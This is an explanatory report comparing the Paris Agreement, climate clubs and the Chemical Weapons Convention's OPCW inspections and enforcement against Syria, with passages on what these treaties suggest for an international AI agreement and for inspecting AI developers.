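The negotiators chose carefully which commitments would be legally binding. On the last day in Paris, American officials noticed that the final draft said developed countries "shall" take economy-wide targets, where they had expected "should". The stronger word could have required a Senate vote, which would probably have failed. The secretariat corrected it as a drafting error, and President Obama joined the agreement on his own authority, which also allowed his successor to leave without asking Congress.

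### Late pledges and rising projections

Parties have been slow to meet even their binding duties. New pledges were due in February 2025, and only about a dozen of the 195 parties met the deadline. By the end of September, 60 had filed or announced one, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*. UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) reports 149 filed pledges as of July 2026. Changemakr's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026) reported that 45 parties had still not filed, and that 12 of those had ignored repeated requests for an explanation from the agreement's compliance committee. The committee responded by inviting them to its next meeting.

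The first reports under the transparency framework were due at the end of 2024. By July 2026, 105 parties, just over half, had met their mandatory reporting duties. Some of the others are not in breach, because the poorest countries and small island states may choose when to report. Still, C2ES (2026), an American think tank, reports that the committee found 208 compliance failures in 2025. That is more than the number of parties, so some countries had presumably missed more than one duty.

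The larger problem is that the pledged cuts are too small. Every year UNEP compares them with the cuts needed to meet the temperature goals. Its 2026 report dropped the scenario in which warming stays at or very near 1.5°C, because that is no longer possible. In the best remaining scenario, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. This requires a 45% cut in emissions between 2025 and 2035, but the new pledges would deliver only 11–15% if every country kept them, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Even keeping warming below 2°C requires a 24% cut, according to UNEP's summary, reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

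UNEP expects 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if countries carry out their pledges and 2.8°C if they continue current policies. A year earlier, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) projected 2.3–2.5°C and 2.8°C. Projected warming under the pledges therefore rose during the round that was supposed to make those pledges more ambitious.

### The American withdrawals

Part of the change came from the United States, which has left the agreement twice. A party can give notice of withdrawal three years after joining and leave a year later. President Trump gave notice in November 2019, on the first day he could, and the exit took effect in November 2020. President Biden rejoined within months. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the country left in January 2026. This time his government is also working to withdraw the country from UN climate work more broadly, according to Scripps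 News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026).

UNEP had estimated that the second exit would add about 0.1°C to projected warming. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) reports that Anne Olhoff, who led the 2026 report, attributed the worse outlook to the exit and to upward revisions of past emissions. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, more than any other country's, though the increase was only about 0.2% of the world total. The exit also made the gap between what countries promise and what their policies will achieve appear to narrow, mainly because UNEP had removed the American promise from the calculation.

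By July 2026, no other country had followed the United States out of the agreement. The remaining parties were the 149 with new pledges and the 45 without. Defenders of Paris can reasonably count this as a success, since the Kyoto Protocol never recovered from the American absence, and Japan, Russia and New Zealand declined targets for its second period.

### What Paris can take credit for

In 2015, UNEP expected 3–3.5°C of warming from the pledges countries had made before the Paris conference. The comparable figure is now 2.6°C. Bill Hare, who heads the research group Climate Analytics, told Inside Climate News in 2025 that Paris had helped steer national policies and public expectations, and that a peak in world emissions before 2030 was in sight (*New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*). Emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015, and by 0.8% a year over the past decade.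 C2ES (2025) also counts it as a gain that rich and poor countries now report progress on their targets under one system.

It is hard to say how much of this Paris caused. Solar capacity has grown seven times faster than forecasters expected in 2015, and cheap panels lower emissions regardless of what a country has signed. Their price began falling before the agreement, with German subsidies and Chinese mass production. Paris may have encouraged investment by signalling that demand would last, but nobody can observe the same decade without it. Changes in method also produced some of the apparent progress, including a third of the 0.3°C improvement UNEP announced in 2025.

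Critics argue that Paris attracted wide membership by imposing weak obligations. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, a 1996 paper by the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, makes the broader argument that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. States gain more by cheating on a demanding treaty, so it needs stronger penalties. Paris avoids this difficulty by requiring little. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* suggests that governments may also hesitate to criticise one another's missed targets for fear of drawing attention to their own.

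Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested the review process in an experiment published in 2016. Small groups of players chose a common target, pledged money towards it and then decided how much to pay. In some groups, the players also reviewed one another's choices. Review raised targets and pledges but had little or no effect on payments. A game among strangers cannot reproduce elections or diplomacy, but the result resembles the gap between what governments have promised under Paris and what they have done. The agreement's critics have the better case on emissions, but its defenders are more persuasive about its success in keeping countries in after the United States, the largest historical emitter, withdrew.

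### Adding a cost for staying outside

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a way to combine wide membership with real obligations. A group of countries would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions, such as $25 a tonne, and put a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside the group. Like the trade ban in the participation game, the tariff would make staying out expensive. In his simulations, tariffs of a few per cent were enough to bring nearly every region into a club with a price of $25. At $100, a large club was hard to hold together even with a 10% tariff.

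The cost of joining rises much faster than the carbon price. Suppose joining at a $25 price would cost a country $4 billion a year, and the tariff for staying out would cost it $6 billion. The country joins. At $50, it has to cut emissions about twice as much, at about twice the average cost, so joining would cost about $16 billion. The tariff would still cost only $6 billion, so the country stays out. A moderate tariff can therefore enforce only a moderate carbon price. Nordhaus acknowledged that a uniform tariff of this kind would also conflict with existing trade law.

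No one has built such a club, but the European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism is related. In full operation since January 2026, it charges importers of steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity for the emissions from making them. The charge per tonne of emissions follows the price of the EU's own carbon allowances, and importers can deduct any carbon price already paid abroad. If allowances cost €80, the importer of a tonne of steel that caused two tonnes of emissions would eventually pay €160, or €100 if the steel's maker had already paid €30 for each tonne emitted. The EU is phasing in the charge until 2034, while it withdraws free allowances from its own factories.

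The EU's carbon border charge depends on how a factory makes its product, not on whether its country belongs to the Paris Agreement. Importers pay little on clean American steel and a lot on Indian steel made with coal, although India is a party to the agreement and the United States is not. The charge does give other governments a reason to price carbon themselves, since they can then collect money that would otherwise go to the EU. Turkey, which sells much of its steel to Europe, passed a law for its own carbon market in 2025. India and China have objected that the charge is protectionist.

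### The case for an AI Paris Agreement

In August 2026, Spain's former foreign minister Ana Palacio proposed a similar framework for AI in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*. She praised the climate treaty for its broad participation and regularly updated commitments, and thought a conventional treaty would be too rigid for a technology that changes quickly. Her framework would have common definitions of frontier models, thresholds for closer scrutiny, mandatory incident reports and independent tests of dangerous systems. Technical bodies would revise the rules, and political bodies would impose consequences on those who ignored them.

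Palacio's proposal takes independent testing and punishment from nuclear non-proliferation. The Paris Agreement has no independent testing and expressly rules out punishment. The United States could join Paris in 2016 only because the treaty did not bind it to a target. A version with mandatory tests and consequences would lose the feature that made broad participation possible, and would need another way to persuade the leading AI countries to join. Harvard International Review doubted that the United States and China would restrain themselves as readily on AI as on climate, because they see AI as a strategic contest. According to the Review, most experts who compare AI with climate favour a scientific body like the UN's climate panel over a treaty. The UN has since created such a body for AI.

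A weaker version, closer to the real Paris Agreement, would ask each state to publish its own AI safety plan and report on it. One government might promise to test every model above a compute threshold, and another to make developers report incidents within three days. UNEP can convert climate pledges into tonnes of emissions and add them up, which is how it knows they fall short. The two AI promises have no common unit, so a stocktake could count them but could hardly calculate how much they improved safety.

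Reports on AI would also be harder to check. Outside analysts can estimate a country's emissions from its fuel production and trade, so they would likely notice if a government understated them by half. Most evidence about frontier AI is held by a few companies. Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI sent an email, and a national report to an AI secretariat could be no better than the information companies had given their government. The most useful part of the Paris Agreement to borrow may be the binding duty to report in a common format.

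### Five-year cycles and single defectors

The Paris Agreement relies on countries having time to improve. Governments made their first pledges around 2015, took stock in 2023, owed new pledges in 2025 and will take stock again in 2028. If a five-year cycle had begun when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, its first review would come at the end of 2027, and pledges written for chatbots would still have been in force during the agent incidents of 2026. Perlo made a similar complaint about the climate negotiations, which took 21 annual conferences to produce the Paris Agreement. He urged governments to draft an AI agreement early, so that it would be ready when the risks became clearer.

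A shorter cycle is possible. Paris already lets a party strengthen its pledge at any time, and the Montreal Protocol's adjustments normally bind all parties after six months. Reviews every six months would overwhelm many of the governments that could not file one climate plan in five years, but the few countries with frontier developers could report more often than the rest. More frequent reviews would keep the rules current but would not make a reluctant government accept stricter ones, which has been the main difficulty with Paris.

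A country's withdrawal weakens a treaty more when that country accounts for much of the activity being regulated. The United States produces about a tenth of the world's emissions, so the Paris Agreement still covered most emissions after the country left. An AI agreement without the United States would leave out OpenAI and most of its leading competitors.

A small defector might also do more damage in AI, depending on how it responds to others' restraint. Suppose ten developers each have a 2% chance a year of causing a disaster that crosses borders. The chance of at least one such disaster in a year is about 18%. If nine of them cut their own risk to 0.1% and the tenth changes nothing, the total falls to about 3%. Most of the benefit remains, much as it does when one country refuses to cut emissions. But the tenth may skip its safety tests to try to overtake the others. If its own risk rises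 to 15%, the total returns to about 16%, even though the other nine have kept their promises.

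## How the OPCW inspects the chemical industry and weapons sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets international inspectors into factories, which neither the Montreal Protocol nor the Paris Agreement does. Governments finished negotiating it in 1992, and it took effect in 1997. At the end of 2024 it had 193 parties, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were outside it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, inspects both military sites and private chemical plants.

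Most OPCW inspections are routine, meaning planned visits to sites that a government has declared. The Convention also lets a government request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another party's territory, but none has done so in almost thirty years.

### A ban on purposes, with lists for the inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits developing, producing, stockpiling and using chemical weapons. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and its type and amount fit that purpose. For example, the Convention allows a waterworks to keep chlorine for treating water but prohibits anyone from putting it in a bomb.

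The rule covers every toxic chemical, so inventing a new one does not get around it. In February 2026, five European governments concluded that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a South American frog toxin that is not on any of the Convention's lists. The OPCW's Director-General replied that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people is a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026).

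But inspectors cannot see what a chemical is intended for, so the Convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what governments must report and where inspectors may go. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX. A party may hold at most one tonne of them in total, and only for research, medicine or protection. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that could contribute to weapons but that industry uses in modest amounts. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ink and mustard gas. Schedule 3 chemicals have large commercial markets. Armies used phosgene, for example, as a poison gas in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics.

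Governments must also declare plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of most other organic chemicals, because an owner could convert some of their equipment to weapons production. These plants make up almost nine-tenths of the sites open to routine inspection.

### Declarations and national authorities

Each party has to pass laws that apply the Convention to its companies. It must also set up a National Authority, an office that collects reports from companies and deals with the OPCW. Australia's law (Australian Government, 2014) makes it an offence to produce scheduled chemicals without a permit, make false statements or interfere with monitoring equipment.

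Each party must send the OPCW a declaration of the previous year's production and trade within 90 days of the end of the year. In 2024, 102 parties submitted declarations, 76 of them on time (OPCW, 2025). As under the Montreal Protocol, staff compare what exporting and importing countries report. The figures did not match for 567 of the 807 larger transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals in 2023. Differences in customs records can explain such mismatches, but with so many, a diversion to a weapons programme would be hard to detect.

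### Destroying the declared weapons

Eight parties declared chemical weapons, and one of them asked the OPCW not to name it. Inspectors compared the weapons in each depot with the declared inventory. When a destruction plant was running, inspectors stayed on site around the clock to check how much of the stockpile went in and that none of it came out.

The United States was the last country to finish destroying its declared chemical weapons, in July 2023, eleven years after its final treaty deadline. By then the OPCW had verified the destruction of all the chemical agents that the parties had declared in the most dangerous category, about 70,494 tonnes. It also confirmed that the parties had destroyed 74 former weapons factories and converted another 23 to peaceful use.

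Few disarmament treaties have eliminated so much, but inspectors could confirm only that governments had destroyed what they declared. Syria, for example, left parts of its programme out of its declaration. Older weapons also remain. By the end of January 2026, Japan had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 declared items its army had abandoned in China.

### One industry inspection, from notice to report

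If the OPCW selects a plant that makes 500 tonnes a year of a solvent ingredient and uses no scheduled chemicals, it must notify the country's National Authority at least 120 hours before inspectors arrive. For a Schedule 2 plant, the minimum is 48 hours.

Escorts from the National Authority meet the inspectors and accompany them. Under guidance from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, these escorts are expected to protect the plant's confidential information and clear up any doubts during the visit. At the plant, managers have up to three hours to explain the layout, processes and safety rules. The inspectors then agree a plan with their hosts and tour the site.

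Inspectors check whether the plant matches its declaration and whether there is any sign of Schedule 1 chemicals. They look at reactors, pipes, storage tanks, ventilation and waste treatment, and they may ask for production records. Heavy protection against toxic leaks, for instance, would be odd at a plant that makes a harmless solvent. The inspectors have 24 hours at this type of plant, unless the host agrees to more, and 96 hours at a Schedule 2 plant.

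If doubts remain, the team can ask plant staff to take a sample while the inspectors watch. A portable instrument separates the chemicals in the sample and identifies each one by comparing its fragments with a library of known substances. The inspectors can set the software to report only chemicals relevant to the Convention, so it does not reveal what else the company makes. Sampling is rare. It took place in 11 of 241 industry inspections in 2015 and 6 of 200 in 2024.

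If a sample has to leave the site, the Director-General sends portions to at least two designated laboratories for separate analysis. To qualify, a laboratory must identify chemicals that the OPCW has hidden in test samples, and it must keep passing such tests. At the end of 2024, 30 laboratories in 25 countries could analyse environmental samples, and 18 in 14 countries could analyse blood and other biomedical samples. The OPCW therefore does not have to rely on a single government's scientists in a disputed case.

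The inspection team gives its hosts written preliminary findings within 24 hours of finishing. It drafts a final report within ten days, and the government can add comments. The Director-General receives the report and any comments within 30 days of the inspection.

Most findings are minor. In 2024, inspectors recorded no unresolved uncertainties about compliance. In 11 of the 200 inspections they found issues that needed further attention, and in 108 they recommended that the government add information to its declaration. Three more teams arrived at plants that did not qualify for inspection, because of errors in the declarations. Routine inspections therefore do a lot to keep declarations accurate, but they cannot reveal a factory that a government has kept out of its declaration.

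### The chance of a visit

If the OPCW inspected a random 5% of plants each year, a given plant would have about a 40% chance of at least one visit in ten years (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).

In 2024, the OPCW inspected 200 of 5,072 eligible sites, or 3.9%. At that rate, the average site would have about a 33% chance of being inspected at least once in ten years, but the chance varies widely by type of plant.

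| Type of site | Eligible sites | Inspected in 2024 | Ten-year chance of a visit, if random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 99% |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 87% |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 24% |
| Other chemical plants | 4,441 | 137 | 27% |

When the OPCW selects Schedule 2 plants for inspection, it takes account of the risk each one poses. For Schedule 3 and other plants, it uses a weighted random draw in which a site that has already been inspected is less likely to come up again. The Convention caps the combined number of Schedule 3 and other plants the OPCW can inspect in one country each year at three plus 5% of the country's declared plants, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 20 plants could receive four inspections, or 20% of the total. A country with 1,000 plants could receive only 20, or 2%, and each of its plants would have about an 18% chance of a visit in ten years.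 The cap limits the burden on large industrial countries, but it also makes each plant less likely to be inspected in the countries where a violator would have the most plants to hide among. Even so, China, which has the world's largest chemical industry, had received 500 industry inspections by November 2024, more than a tenth of the world total, according to the OPCW (2024).

The OPCW does all this with only about 100 inspectors, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026). Its budget for 2026 is €82.9 million, of which €33.2 million is for verification (OPCW, 2025). That is less than OpenAI's search of its own records would have cost over a full year.

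Money still limits the number of inspections. The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year before the COVID-19 pandemic and about 80 in each of 2020 and 2021. The parties approved 210 for 2026, although India argued in *Agenda 10(e)* that the same budget could have covered 241. In March 2026 the Director-General warned that rising travel costs and poor security might prevent the OPCW from completing all 210. When the parties adopted the budget, 32 of them were behind on their payments.

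### Why chemical companies helped to write the rules

The diplomats who negotiated the Convention in Geneva knew little about running a chemical plant. During the 1980s, trade associations from the United States, Europe and Japan advised them on which chemicals to list, what companies could reasonably report and how inspectors should behave. In 1989, Australia hosted a conference in Canberra for officials and industry representatives from more than 60 countries.

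From 1988, governments also held trial inspections at working plants, with their own officials acting as inspectors under the draft rules. Companies could see what an inspector might learn from a pipe layout or a production record, and ask for changes before the rules were final. Britain held similar exercises at military sites, and the results helped persuade other governments that a host could admit inspectors and still protect its secrets.

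Companies had several reasons to cooperate. Iraq had used poison gas in its war with Iran, made partly with chemicals and equipment from Western suppliers, and the industry wanted to separate itself from that trade. It also expected inspections anyway and preferred rules it could accept. The completed Convention also required parties to stop selling Schedule 2 chemicals to non-parties after three years, so American producers stood to lose business if the United States stayed out. They lobbied for ratification, and the Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997.

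In return, companies got strong protection for their secrets. The Convention's annex on confidential information is as legally binding as its main articles (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*). OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements and must keep information confidential even after they leave. Without such protections, concerns about commercial secrecy can help defeat a treaty. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the United States rejected a proposed inspection system for biological weapons partly to protect companies' proprietary information.

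### How a challenge inspection would work

A cheating government would probably leave its weapons plant out of its declaration, so the Convention provides for challenge inspections. Gade (2013), a former OPCW chief inspector, considered them the most significant part of the Convention. Any party can request one at any site in another party, declared or undeclared, but OPCW staff cannot start one themselves. When allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan reached the OPCW, the Director-General told governments that his staff had "no authority to act on its own initiative".

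The requesting government names the site, the rule it believes the other party is breaking and its evidence. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 states, agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Otherwise the inspection goes ahead. The accused government has no vote, and its allies would need that three-quarters majority to protect it.

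The timetable below comes from the treaty text in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. Its hours run from the team's arrival at an airport or other point of entry.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before | The government learns which site the team will inspect |
| By 12 hours after | The government starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
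| By 24 hours | Initial talks about the boundary of the site end |
| By 36 hours | The team reaches the boundary |
| By 108 hours | The team gets access inside |

Under the last deadline, the government and the inspectors can argue at the boundary for up to another 72 hours, so a government can have five days between learning the location and letting anyone in. While they wait, the inspectors can take air and soil samples in a 50-metre strip outside the boundary and check vehicles leaving the site, but they may not search people or personal cars. Once inside, they have 84 hours unless the government agrees to an extension.

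Managed access rules limit what inspectors see inside a site, so that they can check compliance while the host protects unrelated secrets. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical analysis to testing whether listed substances are present. In a complex of 50 similar bunkers, it can ask the inspectors to choose a few at random instead of entering them all. In exceptional cases, it may admit only one inspector to a room.

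A host that uses managed access to refuse full access must still make "every reasonable effort" to show in some other way that the hidden object or room has nothing to do with the alleged violation. For example, it might lift one corner of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

### Why no government has requested one

Governments have preferred methods less confrontational than challenge inspections. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), parties have requested other missions, including technical assistance visits, in which a country invites experts to examine evidence on its own territory. The experts can identify the chemical used without the government having to let its accuser in.

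A challenge inspection also carries risks for the government that requests it. It may have to reveal secret intelligence to make a convincing case. If the accused state moves the evidence during the five days, inspectors could find nothing and appear to clear a guilty state. The Council can also decide afterwards that the request was abusive and ask the accuser to pay some of the cost. The accused might retaliate by requesting an inspection of a sensitive site in the accuser's territory. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that governments tend not to make formal accusations when a great power protects the suspected violator.

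The United States has weakened the inspection mechanism. Its law implementing the Convention allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the Convention gives parties no such right. The Senate also approved the Convention on the condition that samples collected in the country not be sent to laboratories abroad. If the United States used these exceptions, other governments could claim them too.

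Practical obstacles have also accumulated. As of May 2025, 51 parties had not told the OPCW where an inspection team should enter the country, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies it could use. These governments may not expect to receive a team. The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some violations, but after so many years without one, a government planning to cheat has little reason to fear it.

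### The transparency-security trade-off

Challenge inspections are limited partly because an inspection open enough to reveal cheating may also reveal secrets that a rival can exploit. For example, an inspector who enters a base to look for chemical shells may also learn where its air defences are. This is a general problem in arms control, which Coe and Vaynman (2019) call the transparency-security trade-off in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*.

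Coe and Vaynman built a mathematical model in which one state could secretly arm and another wants to prevent it. In their model, an agreement is workable only if inspections make detection likely enough to deter cheating without giving the inspecting state so large a military advantage that it prefers to break the agreement and use that advantage.

A simplified example shows how the requirements can conflict. Suppose a state would gain 6 units by arming secretly if undetected and lose 4 if caught. Cheating no longer benefits the state once the chance of detection reaches 60%, because the expected gain (0.4 × 6) then equals the expected loss (0.6 × 4). Suppose also that the agreement is safe only if inspections reveal no more than 30% of the state's defences. If inspections thorough enough to give a 60% chance of detection reveal half the defences, no agreement can work. If managed access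 cuts what they reveal to 20% without making cheating harder to detect, an agreement becomes possible.

Coe and Vaynman found the same difficulty in several historical cases. They argue that Iraq was not hiding weapons after the 1991 Gulf War, and that it obstructed weapons inspectors because it feared they would help the United States overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction made other governments more suspicious and contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The great powers limited battleships more successfully, because spies could count them without an inspection. Other scholars put more blame on domestic politics, especially hawkish legislators who demand intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks would be easier to satisfy if intrusive inspections were less dangerous to the inspected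 country.

The Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations fit that account well. In 1984 American Vice President George Bush proposed challenge inspections that a government could not refuse. Many observers expected the Soviet Union to reject them, but it accepted the principle in 1987. American officials then began to worry about their own secret sites, and by 1991 the United States was arguing for longer delays and more limited access. Managed access was a compromise between those positions. It was easier to accept because the American and Soviet governments already planned to give up chemical weapons, and because chemists can test for a nerve agent without learning much else about a base.

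### Where managed access would be harder with AI

Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that arms control is hardest when a technology is deeply embedded in both the armed forces and the economy and inspectors cannot easily tell its military uses from its civilian ones. AI has both problems. Inspectors at a chemical plant can check whether a banned substance is present. With AI, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, they would often have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, and the same chips can train a medical model or one that attacks computers.

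A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, would be especially hard to keep secret. A chemical sample reveals little about how a company makes its product profitably, but anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Inspectors could test the model on the developer's own computers without taking a copy. They would then need a way to confirm that the developer had connected them to the right model, since the July incident showed that a company's own logs can contain false entries.

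The timetable would also need to be shorter for AI. Traces of a nerve agent can remain in soil or concrete for years, and trucks leaving a chemical site are visible from its boundary. But an operator could send an AI model elsewhere over a network cable and delete the original well before 108 hours had passed, and inspectors recording vehicles at the gate would not detect it.

The trade-off is most severe at military data centres. At an ordinary base, a commander can cover a radar and still show inspectors an empty chemical store. In a data centre, the same chips might analyse satellite images and later train a prohibited model. Managed access allows a site to log off its computers, but this would hide the evidence inspectors had come to see. More advanced monitoring equipment would not necessarily help, because it can also make spying more effective, as Vaynman argued in *Better Monitoring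 and Better Spying* (2021).

Governments and companies would also have to trust the inspectorate's security. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the OPCW blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails, and its Director-General warned that a successful attack could expose confidential information. An AI inspectorate that held model weights or details of military data centres would attract at least as much interest from attackers.

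An AI inspectorate would also struggle to keep its staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international arms inspectors at $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. Most OPCW inspectors have to leave after seven years, though the OPCW can now rehire some of them. Under the same rule, an AI inspectorate would regularly lose experienced inspectors, and many would probably find work at the companies they had inspected.

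## What the OPCW could do about violations by Syria and Russia

OPCW inspectors report facts, and governments decide how to respond. Syria is the only country they have taken through nearly the whole enforcement procedure. They have never formally found Russia in breach of the Convention, although dozens of them accuse it of using chemical weapons.

### From a finding to a penalty

If OPCW staff doubt that a country is complying and cannot resolve the doubt with its government, they must tell the Executive Council. The Council consults the government and can ask it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the government does not, the Council can recommend a penalty to the Conference of the States Parties, the yearly meeting of all members.

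*Article XII*, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lets the Conference suspend some of a violating country's rights in the organisation. In serious cases, the Conference can also recommend collective measures, such as halting sales of certain chemicals to the country, and it must bring the gravest cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. It cannot fine a country, use force against it or expel it, and expulsion would in any case release the violator from inspections.

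The Council and the Conference count votes differently, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article VIII*. A Council decision on a matter of substance needs the votes of two-thirds of all members, or 28 of 41, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The Conference must first try to reach consensus. If it cannot, it waits 24 hours and then decides by two-thirds of the countries voting for or against, so abstentions do not count.

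The treaty is less clear about who decides that a country has broken it. In *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Trapp (2019) recalled that some negotiators wanted each government to judge for itself, while others expected the Council to decide. Trapp, a chemist who advised the negotiators and later worked at the OPCW, inferred from the voting rules that the Council has this power. He described the Council's use of it as a political process that worked well until the war in Syria.

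### Syria's stockpile and the attacks that followed

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, an opposition-held area outside Damascus. More than 1,400 civilians died, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), though some estimates are much lower. UN inspectors confirmed the use of sarin but had no mandate to say who had fired it.

The United States blamed the government of Bashar al-Assad and threatened air strikes. Russia, Assad's ally, then agreed with the United States on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Convention on 14 September, and two weeks later the Security Council unanimously endorsed the plan in Resolution 2118. The resolution provided for penalties if Syria cheated, but imposing them would take another vote, which Russia could veto.

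The first part of the plan went well. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*, and ships carried most of them out in 2014, during the civil war. OPCW (2026) reports that the countries that received these chemicals have destroyed all of them. Inspectors also verified the destruction of Syria's 27 declared production facilities.

However, Syria had not declared everything. OPCW experts eventually identified 26 problems with its declaration, and attacks continued. Some of the attacks involved chlorine, which Syria could legally own.

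In 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created a joint UN-OPCW investigation to identify the attackers. The investigators blamed Syrian forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. They also blamed the Islamic State group for two attacks.

In February 2017, Russia and China vetoed sanctions over the earlier attacks. That autumn, Russia vetoed three proposals to extend the joint investigation, the last for only 30 days. It argued that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun and had relied on samples that others had collected. The investigators had stayed away because the area was dangerous. This was a weakness in their evidence, but ending the investigation did not correct it.

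### A mandate to name the attacker

The OPCW could still say whether someone had used chemical weapons in Syria, but not who had used them. In June 2018, the Conference, where no country has a veto, met in a special session at the request of Britain and ten other governments. A nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury that March had given them a further reason to request it.

The resulting decision, OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), required the organisation's staff to identify those responsible for attacks in Syria that the joint investigation had not reported on. For attacks elsewhere, it lets the Director-General provide experts to help identify the attackers if the country where the attack happened is investigating it and asks for help.

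The vote was 82 to 24. OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session of the Conference* (2018) lists 152 governments as taking part, so up to 46 abstained. None of the opponents' five proposed amendments received more than 23 votes. In November, the Conference voted 82 to 30 against a Russian-backed attempt to curb the new powers, as The Moscow Times (2018) reported. It then voted 99 to 27 for a budget that included money for the new investigators, although budgets had usually passed by consensus.

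The new Investigation and Identification Team published its first report in April 2020. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once around the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, OPCW staff had never before formally accused a party of using chemical weapons. By January 2026 the team had issued five reports on seven attacks. It attributed one attack to Islamic State and the other six to Syrian forces.

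### Five years without a vote

In July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks and the rest of its programme. The motion received 29 votes, one more than it needed. Syria did not comply, so in April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for the Council and hold office in the organisation. No member had received this penalty before.

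The suspension did Assad little harm. Syria was still bound by the Convention but held no formal consultations about its declaration with the OPCW's experts for more than two and a half years, until late 2023, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, in Briefing, Told 'Gaps, Inconsistencies and Discrepancies' Persist*. In November 2023, the Conference went further and urged governments to prevent the transfer of toxic chemicals, and equipment for making them, to Syria. Russia answered that Syria had fully met its obligations under Resolution 2118.

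| Date | Body | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | Security Council | Sanctions over chemical attacks | 9 | 3 | 3 | Vetoed |
| October 2017 | Security Council | One more year for the joint investigation | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed |
| 16 November 2017 | Security Council | One more year for the joint investigation | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed |
| 17 November 2017 | Security Council | 30 more days for the joint investigation | 12 | 2 | 1 | Vetoed |
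| June 2018 | OPCW Conference | Power to identify attackers | 82 | 24 | Up to 46 | Adopted |
| July 2020 | OPCW Council | 90-day deadline for Syria | 29 | 3 | 9 | Adopted |
| April 2021 | OPCW Conference | Suspension of Syria's rights | 87 | 15 | 34 | Adopted |
| November 2023 | OPCW Conference | Collective measures against Syria | 69 | 10 | 45 | Adopted |

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government began to cooperate. Inspectors learned of more than 100 sites that may have been part of the programme, in addition to the 26 Assad had declared, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. Syria has handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents and given inspectors access to witnesses and sites they could not enter before. Landmines and outside forces' attacks on suspected sites have made the work harder.

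In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of bombs and rockets that Assad's government had never declared. Syria counted more than 70, along with ingredients for sarin. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 bombs, which were empty, as Defence24 pointed out. They were the first chemical munitions whose destruction the OPCW had confirmed in Syria since 2014.

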